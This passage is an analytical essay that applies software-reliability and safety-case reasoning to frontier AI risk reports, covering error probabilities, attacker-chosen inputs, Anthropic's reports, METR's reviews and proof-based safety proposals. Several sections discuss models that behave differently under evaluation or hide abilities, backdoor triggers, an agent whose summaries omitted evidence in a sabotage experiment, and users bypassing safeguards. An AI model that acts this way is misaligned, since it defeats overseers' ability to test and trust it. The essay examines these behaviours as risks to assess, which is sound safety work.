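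Suppose the risk calculated in a safety case is 1 in a million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong. The total risk depends on how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |
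| Certain | 1,001 in a million |

In the fourth row, the calculated risk contributes only 1% of the total. Reducing it from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would barely change the total, whereas halving the chance of error would nearly halve it. In the second row, the two sources of risk contribute equally, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of error outweighs a small estimate only if the system is also fairly dangerous when the argument fails.

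Some published probability estimates are smaller than almost any doubt about the arguments behind them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist named Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model implies the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of administrations. These are loose comparisons for a machine-checked proof, but they suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a modest estimate of the chance of error in an argument that people have only read.

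They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

For verified software, the calculations correspond roughly to the proof steps, and the model to the specification and the verification assumptions. Suppose the theory is 99.99% likely to be adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.999%. The chance of a flaw is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the model, so a better proof checker would not noticeably reduce it. The records of seL4 and CompCert fit this pattern, since most of their known problems were in what the proofs assumed or omitted.

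In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) apply similar reasoning to new aircraft. If regulators are 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and it could be as high as 10⁻³ if they are wrong, then the lowest risk they can claim for the next flight is about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the official figure. The paper recommends cautious early use, because accident-free flights gradually rule out the worst possibilities. With 80% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 10⁻⁵ per flight, about 1,000 accident-free flights would bring the upper limit on the next flight's risk down to 10⁻⁴.

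Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that uncertainty about an argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They agree that this can happen in general, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly every alternative is higher. The second is that the problem is hopeless because any new argument might also be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. That is correct, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to doubt that two arguments written by similar people are independent.

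### Attackers choose their inputs

The estimates from clean operation depend on future inputs resembling past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can test a program in one environment and reliably calculate its failure rate in another. An attacker creates the most extreme change of environment by searching for inputs that cause failures and then using only those.

Suppose a defect appears on one in 10¹² ordinary inputs. A million random tests have a one in a million chance of exposing it, and a service that handles a billion inputs a year has a 0.1% chance of failing in that year. An attacker who reads the code and works out the right input can cause the failure every time, which raises the failure probability per input from 10⁻¹² to 1 with no change to the code. FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw was this kind of defect, because ordinary videos never come near the 65,000 slices per frame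 that trigger it.

For a possibly perfect program, a clean record limits the chance of failure on ordinary inputs much more than the chance that an attacker has a defect to find. If the probability of perfection before testing is p = 0.9, then after 1,000 clean trials the chance of failure on the next ordinary input is at most 1 in 24,000. But if the program has a defect, its failure rate q may be so small that 1,000 random trials would be very unlikely to trigger it. The chance that an attacker has something to find can therefore still be close to 10%, about 2,400 times the bound for the next ordinary input.

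A proof that covers every input is more useful here than operating history, because if the program is perfect for all inputs, attackers gain nothing by choosing them. But the p in this calculation must refer to all inputs an attacker can supply, not just those ordinary users supply. The hospital's binary search, for example, would no longer count as perfect if an attacker could load a billion-item list.

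Failed attacks can also count as trials. If 300 attackers try separately and none succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attackers would succeed. The bound applies only to future attackers with similar skill, tools and time. It also understates the danger, because one successful attacker can publish the method for others to use.

### What happens when searchers improve

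Defect-discovery models describe how many defects remain after a period of search. Suppose a program starts with N defects, each with its own failure rate λ, and testers fix each defect the first time it causes a failure. After t hours, a defect is still present with probability e^(−λt), so its average contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). This has the same shape as q(1 − q)ⁿ, and its maximum is 1/(e × t). The program's average remaining failure rate is therefore at most N/(e × t).

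Audits and testing usually remove the easiest defects first. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's 1984 study of some large systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. A single user would almost certainly never see that error, but a million computers running the program continuously would produce it about every two days.

In 1999 Brady, Anderson and Ball used a model inspired by statistical physics to explain why large systems improve so slowly. A simple version assumes that a system has as many defects that each appear once in 100 hours as defects that appear once in 1,000 or 10,000 hours. The total failure rate then falls inversely with total testing time, so testers must double that time to halve the rate.

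In practice, reliability can improve even more slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Fixes can also add defects, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from Adams that in some large, old systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

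Some engineers hoped to extrapolate from the falling failure rate instead of testing until it reached the target. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate fell about fourfold with each bug removed. To reach the aircraft requirement, testers would have needed to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

The even-spread model also predicts a burst of discoveries when a much faster searcher arrives, because every tenfold increase in total effort should reveal the same number of defects. Suppose reviewers found ten defects as their total effort grew from 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Another 1,000 hours should reveal only about 0.4 more on average, so they will most likely find nothing and may conclude that the program is clean. Yet a search worth another 90,000 of their hours should find about ten. If an AI system can do that much in a week,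 the burst will follow a long quiet period, even though the program hasn't become any worse.

Forecasting from the old discovery curve means assuming that a better searcher is just a faster version of the old one, which is only partly true. When a new method can find defects that the old ones could not, like the FFmpeg flaw that fuzzing missed, the forecast will be too low. It can also be too high, because a small program may run out of defects. Curl may be close to that point for the kinds of flaws that current tools can find.

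### Fifteen years without a failure

These tools give very different results for the same clean record. The table compares one machine with 1,000 machines, each of which has run continuously for fifteen years (about 131,000 hours) without a failure.

| Assumption | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None about the prior; 95% confidence | Less than one failure in 5 years | Less than one failure in 5,000 machine-years |
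| Flat prior | 50% chance of another 15 clean years | 50% chance of another 15 clean years for all 1,000 |
| 90% chance of perfection | Expected rate at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and at least a 90% chance of never failing | Expected rate at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and at least a 90% chance of never failing |

By the rule of three, about 23,000 machines would have had to run for all 15 years without a failure to support a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours. Given a 90% chance that the software is perfect, about 310 machines would bring the expected rate down to that level. The number of machines matters as much as the number of years, so a developer who reports only the years has not given enough information to calculate the rate. Unreported failures would also weaken the result.

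Engineers call this kind of evidence "proven in use". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) includes it among several ideas found in the certification and licensing of critical systems. The evidence is weaker when the program has changed, because hours of operation on an old version count towards a new one only if the changes did no harm.

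A high prior probability of perfection is reasonable for seL4's proved code, which has had a clean record for more than 15 years, if perfection means that the code matches its specification. The developers redo the proofs after each change, so this prior carries over to new versions better than operating hours do. This prior also holds against malicious programs.

The same prior would be wrong for the claim that no program can crash the kernel. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single fault refutes a claim of perfection, and the cache crash on 32-bit Arm was such a fault in a verified configuration. Repairing it doesn't restore the 15-year count for the surrounding code. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that another fault of this kind remains, and expects skilled attackers to find it, the risk of a successful attack is about 5%, no matter how certain the proof is.

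## Confidence and known errors in safety cases for frontier models

AI companies have begun to publish documents that argue, claim by claim, that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These documents are the field's closest equivalent to the safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. Outsiders have reviewed only a few of them, but reviewers and the companies themselves have already found errors. Most of these errors fit well into the four classes of error that survive in verified software.

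### Templates and risk reports

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work from a template, which is a safety case with the evidence left blank. Goemans and colleagues wrote it for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One supporting claim is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

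A developer can check whether a model could help with conventional attacks by measuring what it can do. New kinds of attack are harder to test for, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on noticing such attacks after release and taking the model offline. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring for unknown attacks always leaves some doubt. Their method requires someone to assess the risk from that doubt, which is difficult when nobody can describe the attack. They suggest placing more emphasis on resilience.

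Risk reports are finished arguments about particular models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on Anthropic's models of that summer. They concluded that there was a very low, "but not fully negligible", risk that the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what the developers intend. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report. Anthropic has since published longer reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them.

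| Report | Claim | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Used redacted and unredacted drafts |
| February 2026, automated research | Very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate |
| August 2026, misalignment | Low risk, raised from very low | "Relatively lightweight", based on the report alone |
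| August 2026, automated research | Low risk | Agreed, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold |

Other companies' arguments reach the public in different forms. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote the assessment itself, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. FutureSearch (2026) cites a much shorter statement from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which lists two thresholds for automated AI research as "not reached". A reader who wants to challenge a verdict like that has to find the argument for it elsewhere.

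Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is in effect a safety case, though it is not called one. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have concealed strong abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claim 7 is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which every safety case assumes but few software teams have written down. The claims express likelihood in words instead of numbers. The report also includes a review by Claude, which cannot count as an independent reviewer of an argument about Claude models.

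METR's independence also has limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. METR studied automated research in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked with the company's data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment except free use of the models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could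 lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

### From leaf claims to the top claim

Words like "low" and "unlikely" don't tell a reader how doubts about ten separate claims add up. Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby that Barrett and colleagues apply, has a procedure for this. It deals with the logic first and the probabilities last:

1. The developer breaks the top claim into subclaims, down to the leaf claims. Every step also has a side-claim, which states why the subclaims or the evidence are enough.
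2. Critics look for defeaters. If a defeater turns out to be right, or nobody can settle it, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.
3. The developer changes the system or the argument to remove the defeaters, and assesses and accepts the risk from any small doubts that remain.
4. Only then does anyone assign a probability to each leaf claim and side-claim and combine them.

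The order matters because high confidence in a case's claims does not make up for an unanswered defeater. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of every claim, and a critic asks whether the safeguards run on all of the company's services. Until the developer finds out, the top claim is unsupported, so the probability assigned to it is meaningless.

Barrett and colleagues worked through the last step for a small fragment of the cyberattack template. The fragment's top claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, the company updates its safety case within another five, and it takes the model offline within one more. Each subclaim needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is good enough. A final side-claim is that the three subclaims together establish the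 seven-day limit. The argument therefore has seven components and fails if any one of them fails.

If the components are independent, the confidence in the fragment is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

The alternative is to add up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 minus the confidence in it:

P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Barrett and colleagues began with illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. These multiply to 43%, and including the side-claims reduced the result to about 20%. The doubts summed to more than 1, so the lower bound was negative and they rounded it up to zero. They then worked backwards and found that 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component.

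Multiplying seven confidences of 99.3% gives 0.993⁷, or about 95.2%. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives 4.9%, which leaves confidence of at least 95.1%.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.2% | At least 95.1% |
| 97% | 80.8% | At least 79% |
| 90% | 47.8% | At least 30% |

If a safety argument for a new AI model depends on seven independent claims, each held with 97% confidence, there is almost a one in five chance that the argument fails. A full safety case is far longer. With 70 such claims, each would need about 99.93% confidence for the whole argument to reach 95%.

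It is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence. Suppose the claim about monitoring meant only that it has a 99.3% chance of detecting the next attack. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would have to stage 427 attacks and detect every one, since 0.993⁴²⁷ is just under 5%. The staged attacks would also have to resemble the real ones, and nobody can arrange that for new kinds of attack.

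When there is no such record, Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with the Delphi method, which normally asks several experts for estimates, but using language models in place of the experts. They argue that the results are easier to reproduce and inspect than those from a human panel. The estimates can still be wrong, however, and models with similar training may share mistakes, as the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

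### What the number leaves out

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but summing the doubts does not require it. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. It equals that sum when no two of the failures can happen together.

Connections between the claims can make the true figure higher than either method gives. For example, the same staff and budget might support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. If that shared staff and budget were the only source of doubt, the claims would all hold or all fail. With 97% confidence in each of the seven components, confidence in the fragment could be anywhere from 79% to 97%.

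Both methods also penalise careful work. Suppose a developer notices an unstated assumption and adds it to the case as an eighth component with 97% confidence. The product falls from 81% to 78%, even though the case relied on that assumption all along and now states it openly. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by adjusting the numbers by hand. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. It is probably better to use the numbers to find the weakest claim within a case, and not to compare totals between cases.

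Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of calculation mainly for less critical systems. For a catastrophic risk, even 95% confidence in the argument would be far too little by itself, because the remaining 5% doubt would usually greatly outweigh a calculated risk of one in ten million.

### When separate lines of argument help

The seven-component fragment is fragile because every component has to hold. When a claim has two separate lines of support, only one has to hold. If each line has 81% confidence and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. Confidence in the claim is then about 96%, even though no component is above 97%. Barrett and colleagues allow for this when the lines depend on sufficiently different mechanisms.

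Suppose the two lines share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the developer is 90% sure of the assumption and 90% sure of everything else in each line, confidence in each line is again 81%. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and both lines fail. There is a further 0.9% chance (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) that the assumption is right but both lines fail for other reasons. That leaves about 89% confidence that at least one line holds, and adding more lines with the same assumption can never raise it above 90%.

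Anthropic's August report has an argument of this form. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it are weaker. The report separately rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment, in which auditors look for bad behaviour, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training and on an examination of the actual training. A conclusion can legitimately be stronger than any of the claims supporting it if those claims are independent enough.

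The alignment assessment's contribution depends on its detection rate. Suppose the other three reasons leave a 10% chance of such a flaw, and the auditors find nothing. If they would detect three-quarters of such flaws, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9), or 2.7%, by Bayes' theorem. With the 22% detection rate from the hardest models in *AuditBench*, it falls only to 8%.

The lines of evidence probably overlap as well. Experience with earlier models is reassuring because people looked for severe misalignment in them and found none. If they used similar methods, they would have missed the same flaws that today's auditors miss. "Very unlikely" may still be right, but the report would be more convincing if it estimated this overlap.

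### A threshold the evidence could not resolve

In an AI safety case, the counterpart of a specification error is a claim or threshold that was meant to rule out a harm but that a model can satisfy while the harm remains possible. Anthropic's reports on automated research provide the best-documented example.

AI models that do AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models. The February 2026 report argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that this argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Even if the claim about automation was true, much of the danger it was meant to address could already have been present.

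Anthropic revised its threshold and addressed acceleration directly in the August report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products. Anthropic also said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

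In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold at that time. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and judged that the company had by then crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

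METR also published its own estimate for October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

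The August claim concerned the effect of AI on research, whereas METR's estimate covers progress from all causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, so on the simplest reading, AI alone had raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8 in October. The August sentence may therefore have been literally true, but it placed the company on one side of a threshold when the evidence did not establish which side it was on. A range would have been better because it would have shown readers how close the company was to the threshold.

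Brinsa describes a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, largely agreed with METR's assessment. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was difficult to pin down by how much. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

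Outsiders still cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which may be a good reason to redact, particularly if the worry is that AI progress is too fast. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. The public therefore has to take METR's word for the central leaf claims, whereas a reader of the seL4 proofs can rerun the proof checker.

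### Tests, settings and tools

Almost every argument from test results assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or hide an ability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 addresses this assumption in one part. METR's review in March 2026 disagreed mainly with that part, arguing that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). The August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

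These reviews document the concern that models may behave differently under test, but so far none identifies a published conclusion that proved false for that reason. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that recognised its tests would produce clean results. The cache assumption in the seL4 proofs was easier to deal with, because anyone who ran the right sequence of steps would see the crash.

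Using a model in a setting that its safety case does not cover is like running unproved code. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover the company's contractors until April 2026. Over those eleven months, the unprotected chats averaged about 400,000 a day.

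Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report. After finding it, the company retroactively gave a worse rating to the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web considers this the most serious thing in the August document. The number of exchanges probably exaggerates the danger, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and a company knows who they are. Still, a claim that the filters protected the models was wrong for most of a year, and no test of the filters themselves could have revealed the error, because finding it required checking whether they were running on every route to the model.

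Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many system failures to drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that the analysis covers the mechanism and its direct users but overlooks the organisation around them. An assessment that treats an AI product as a model plus its filters can easily miss a group of contractors.

Evaluation tools, like proof tools, also fail in simpler ways. The February report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. IronFleet's build program made a similar mistake with the prover's crash message. One answer matters in a small survey, and METR also criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests,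 showed that the model could not do the research in question.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another error of this kind in December 2026. Its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for models to attack, had a setup error that gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run. If the error affected the result, it made the models look more capable than they were, so a safety case that used the result would err towards caution. The survey error instead made the evidence more reassuring. Such errors are probably more likely to survive, because people have less reason to investigate a result that lets them go ahead.

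A test can also stop being useful without containing any mistake. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning its models solved nearly all the tasks. Such tests can no longer support a claim that a model lacks the ability, or measure how far the model exceeds the level they test. ai.rud.is notes that the company kept its rating at "low" but with noticeably less confidence.

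### Practices that the software record supports

A developer should state what a claim leaves out in the same place as the claim. The best evidence is Heiser's slide about seL4, which could mislead anyone who remembered the "provably impossible" list but not the exclusions. The August report has sections on limitations and on matters outside its scope, but they start some forty pages after the first claim they qualify, and few executives will read that far. A useful disclosure of the contractor gap would have been one line: "The filters block help with biological weapons on the following services, and nobody has checked the others."

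A safety case should name the configuration it covers. Most of the critical defects fixed in seL4 since 2024 were in builds that the proofs did not cover. For an AI model, the configuration should include the version, the safeguards, the tools it can use and the people who have access to it. Some reviewers already do part of this. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) limits the conclusion of "very low risk" to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The conclusion therefore does not apply to Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced before METR finished the review.

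According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. This saves work, but it resembles counting an old program's hours of operation as evidence that a new version is reliable. It is safe only if the scope excludes every change that could invalidate the assessment, and AI developers know much less than programmers about which changes those are.

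Unless defects found after approval are published, nobody can tell how often approved safety cases turn out to be wrong. The seL4 Foundation's advisories are a good model because they give each defect's cause, the versions affected and whether those include verified configurations. Anthropic has started publishing corrections. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a changelog, which records a material correction that a silent edit would have hidden. The corrected entry says that a test covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

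Disclosing errors puts a company at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August revelations alarming but thought moderately better of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about them. Not every reader will be so generous, and a competitor that publishes nothing has no errors to explain. Huang and colleagues had the same problem in their survey of verified systems, since teams mostly published their successes. A common reporting rule would help, because readers could then infer something from a company's silence.

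**Reopening the case when reviewers improve.** Claude Mythos Preview crashed open-source programs at about 300 entry points where an earlier model had found nothing. An alignment audit from a year ago could be as out of date as that earlier model's results. Repeating the audit should take fairly little effort if the developer has kept the old model and the transcripts. Even rereading the transcripts alone could be worthwhile, as suggested by the sabotage experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, in which the agent's summaries left out clear evidence.

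Reviews at fixed dates may be too slow. Anthropic's second report covered February to July. If its models are now improving twice as fast as before, six months brings about as much progress as a year used to. Instead, the arrival of a stronger auditor could count as a defeater for every claim that rests on an older audit. Under Assurance 2.0, those claims would be unsupported until someone repeated the audit. Developers would dislike this rule, and it would need some limit, such as reopening only the most important claims.

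Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism for a safety case, by the team that wrote it, by colleagues who did not work on it and by outsiders, with revisions after each. They compare this to a trial, where each side argues as strongly as it can and the biases partly cancel. In their example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed this to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

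That is a single anecdote, but the experiment by Braz and colleagues is firmer support for hiring people to attack as well as review. Reviewers who were told to look for security problems found far more of them. The Space Shuttle's record also improved after independent reviewers arrived, though NASA made other changes at about the same time.

The evidence for payment is weaker. The thirty reviewers in the Berkeley study were paid and mostly did badly. Payment from the developer also gives an outsider a reason to be agreeable. METR avoids this by taking no payment from developers, although it still depends on companies for access. A reward for each defeater that holds up, like the bounties that software firms offer for bugs, would give reviewers a reason to look for errors. The developer could also add a few known errors to the copy it sends out, such as a missing survey answer counted as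 a "no" or a service without filters, and publish the share that the attackers found.

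## Whether lessons from software carry over to AI models

The argument from the software record to AI models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intensive review left harmful defects in small programs with precise specifications.
2. A frontier AI model is far larger than those programs, and nobody can fully specify what it should do or read how it works.
3. Size, vagueness and opacity all make review less effective.
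4. Equally intensive review of an AI model should therefore leave more harmful defects.

The serious defects in seL4 and CompCert were in places where the specification stopped or was wrong, while the proved code met its specification. The record therefore supports a slightly different premise from the opening one: review works very well where people can state exactly what the software should do and prove that it does it, and much less well elsewhere. Almost nothing in an AI model can be specified and proved in this way. AI models most resemble the unproved programs in the record, such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so correcting the premise makes the conclusion more worrying.

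A rule of thumb about bugs per 1,000 lines of code shouldn't be applied to a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. One wrong character can crash a program, but engineers routinely round off a model's parameters to save memory, and the model behaves much as before. Size therefore matters less than it seems to, even though a small language model has a few billion parameters and the first proved version of seL4 had only 8,700 lines of C. The number of different situations a system must handle is a better measure, and a general-purpose model does badly on that too, because people can ask it for anything.

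### Why AI models may be harder to review

Software reviewers can usually compare a program with a statement of what it should do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world that no specification lists. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

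Without a specification, a reviewer can see a failure and not recognise it. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) gives the example of a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. The rule of three assumes that testers recognise every failure, so missing failures of this kind would make a system look more reliable than it is.

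Reviewers also can't read a model's parameters as they read code. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a small model is far too large for today's verification tools. Treating its parameters as real numbers would simplify the proofs but make them irrelevant to the model that actually runs. In a common 32-bit format, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven digits. Jon Bentley's proof of binary search went wrong because it also ignored the limits of computer arithmetic. Researchers have proved facts about toy language models, but the computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much.

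This leaves testing as the main method, and testing missed many software defects that readers or provers later found. Dalrymple and colleagues point to research on hidden triggers that are cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know them. They also note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

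The effects of a repair are also harder to contain in an AI model. OpenBSD's developers fixed a 27-year-old flaw by changing three lines, and anyone could see what else the change might affect, but retraining a model to remove one unwanted behaviour can alter any of its other behaviour. Hollander observes that a system trained end to end has almost no components, so engineers cannot check only the part that changed and keep their old results for the rest. He recommends full verification of every new version. His company, Foretellix, sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles and would benefit if developers took this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

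Finally, a model may behave differently because someone is examining it. Ordinary programs do this only if a programmer makes them, as Volkswagen's engineers did with software that recognised emissions tests, but a model could learn to do it without anyone intending it. If a dangerous model would pass a test as often as a safe one, passing the test is no evidence of safety, however many times the developer repeats it. However, auditors can examine a model in ways they can't examine a person. They can restart it from the same state, change one detail and compare the results, and they can retrain it to bring out abilities it may not show when tested.

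### Why the comparison may be too pessimistic

A safety case must show that risk is below some threshold, and a system with many defects can meet that requirement. The Space Shuttle flew with software errors that could have destroyed it, but the conditions that would have triggered them never occurred. Most defects are also minor. In German's study of military aircraft software, only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

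That 1% figure is hard to apply to AI. German's analysts could call an anomaly harmless because they knew which instrument or valve the program controlled. The same false statement about chemistry from a chatbot might be harmless in a school essay but dangerous in a laboratory. A failure's rarity also gives little protection against people who search for the input that triggers it.

A stronger reason for optimism is that engineers can sometimes specify a whole system without specifying its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. Nobody can formally define a correctly recognised pedestrian, but engineers can state rules for the car as a whole, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles. Similarly, a developer who cannot define good behaviour for a model may still be able to define what the product around it must never do, such as sending money without a person's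 approval.

A system with several layers of defence can also tolerate some failures. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that the layers fail independently, particularly when they are language models with similar training. A language model and a fixed spending limit are much less likely to fail for the same reason than two such models are.

Because a model has no specification and its parameters are unreadable, claims about its intentions or hidden abilities are very hard to support. Claims about what a product can do are easier to support, because layers of safeguards can help and some of those layers are ordinary software. Much of the dispute about proof-based safety is over how much claims about products can cover.

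### Two proposals for guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, they reason, it cannot do what is provably impossible. Their plan has three steps:

1. Neural networks learn how to perform a task.
2. AI systems turn what the networks learned into ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification under human control.
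3. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any code that lacks one.

The program that people end up using would generally not be a neural network. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy version in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool translated the network into Python, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the result adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. This does demonstrate the plan, but addition has a very short specification, and most of the work people give to frontier models has none.

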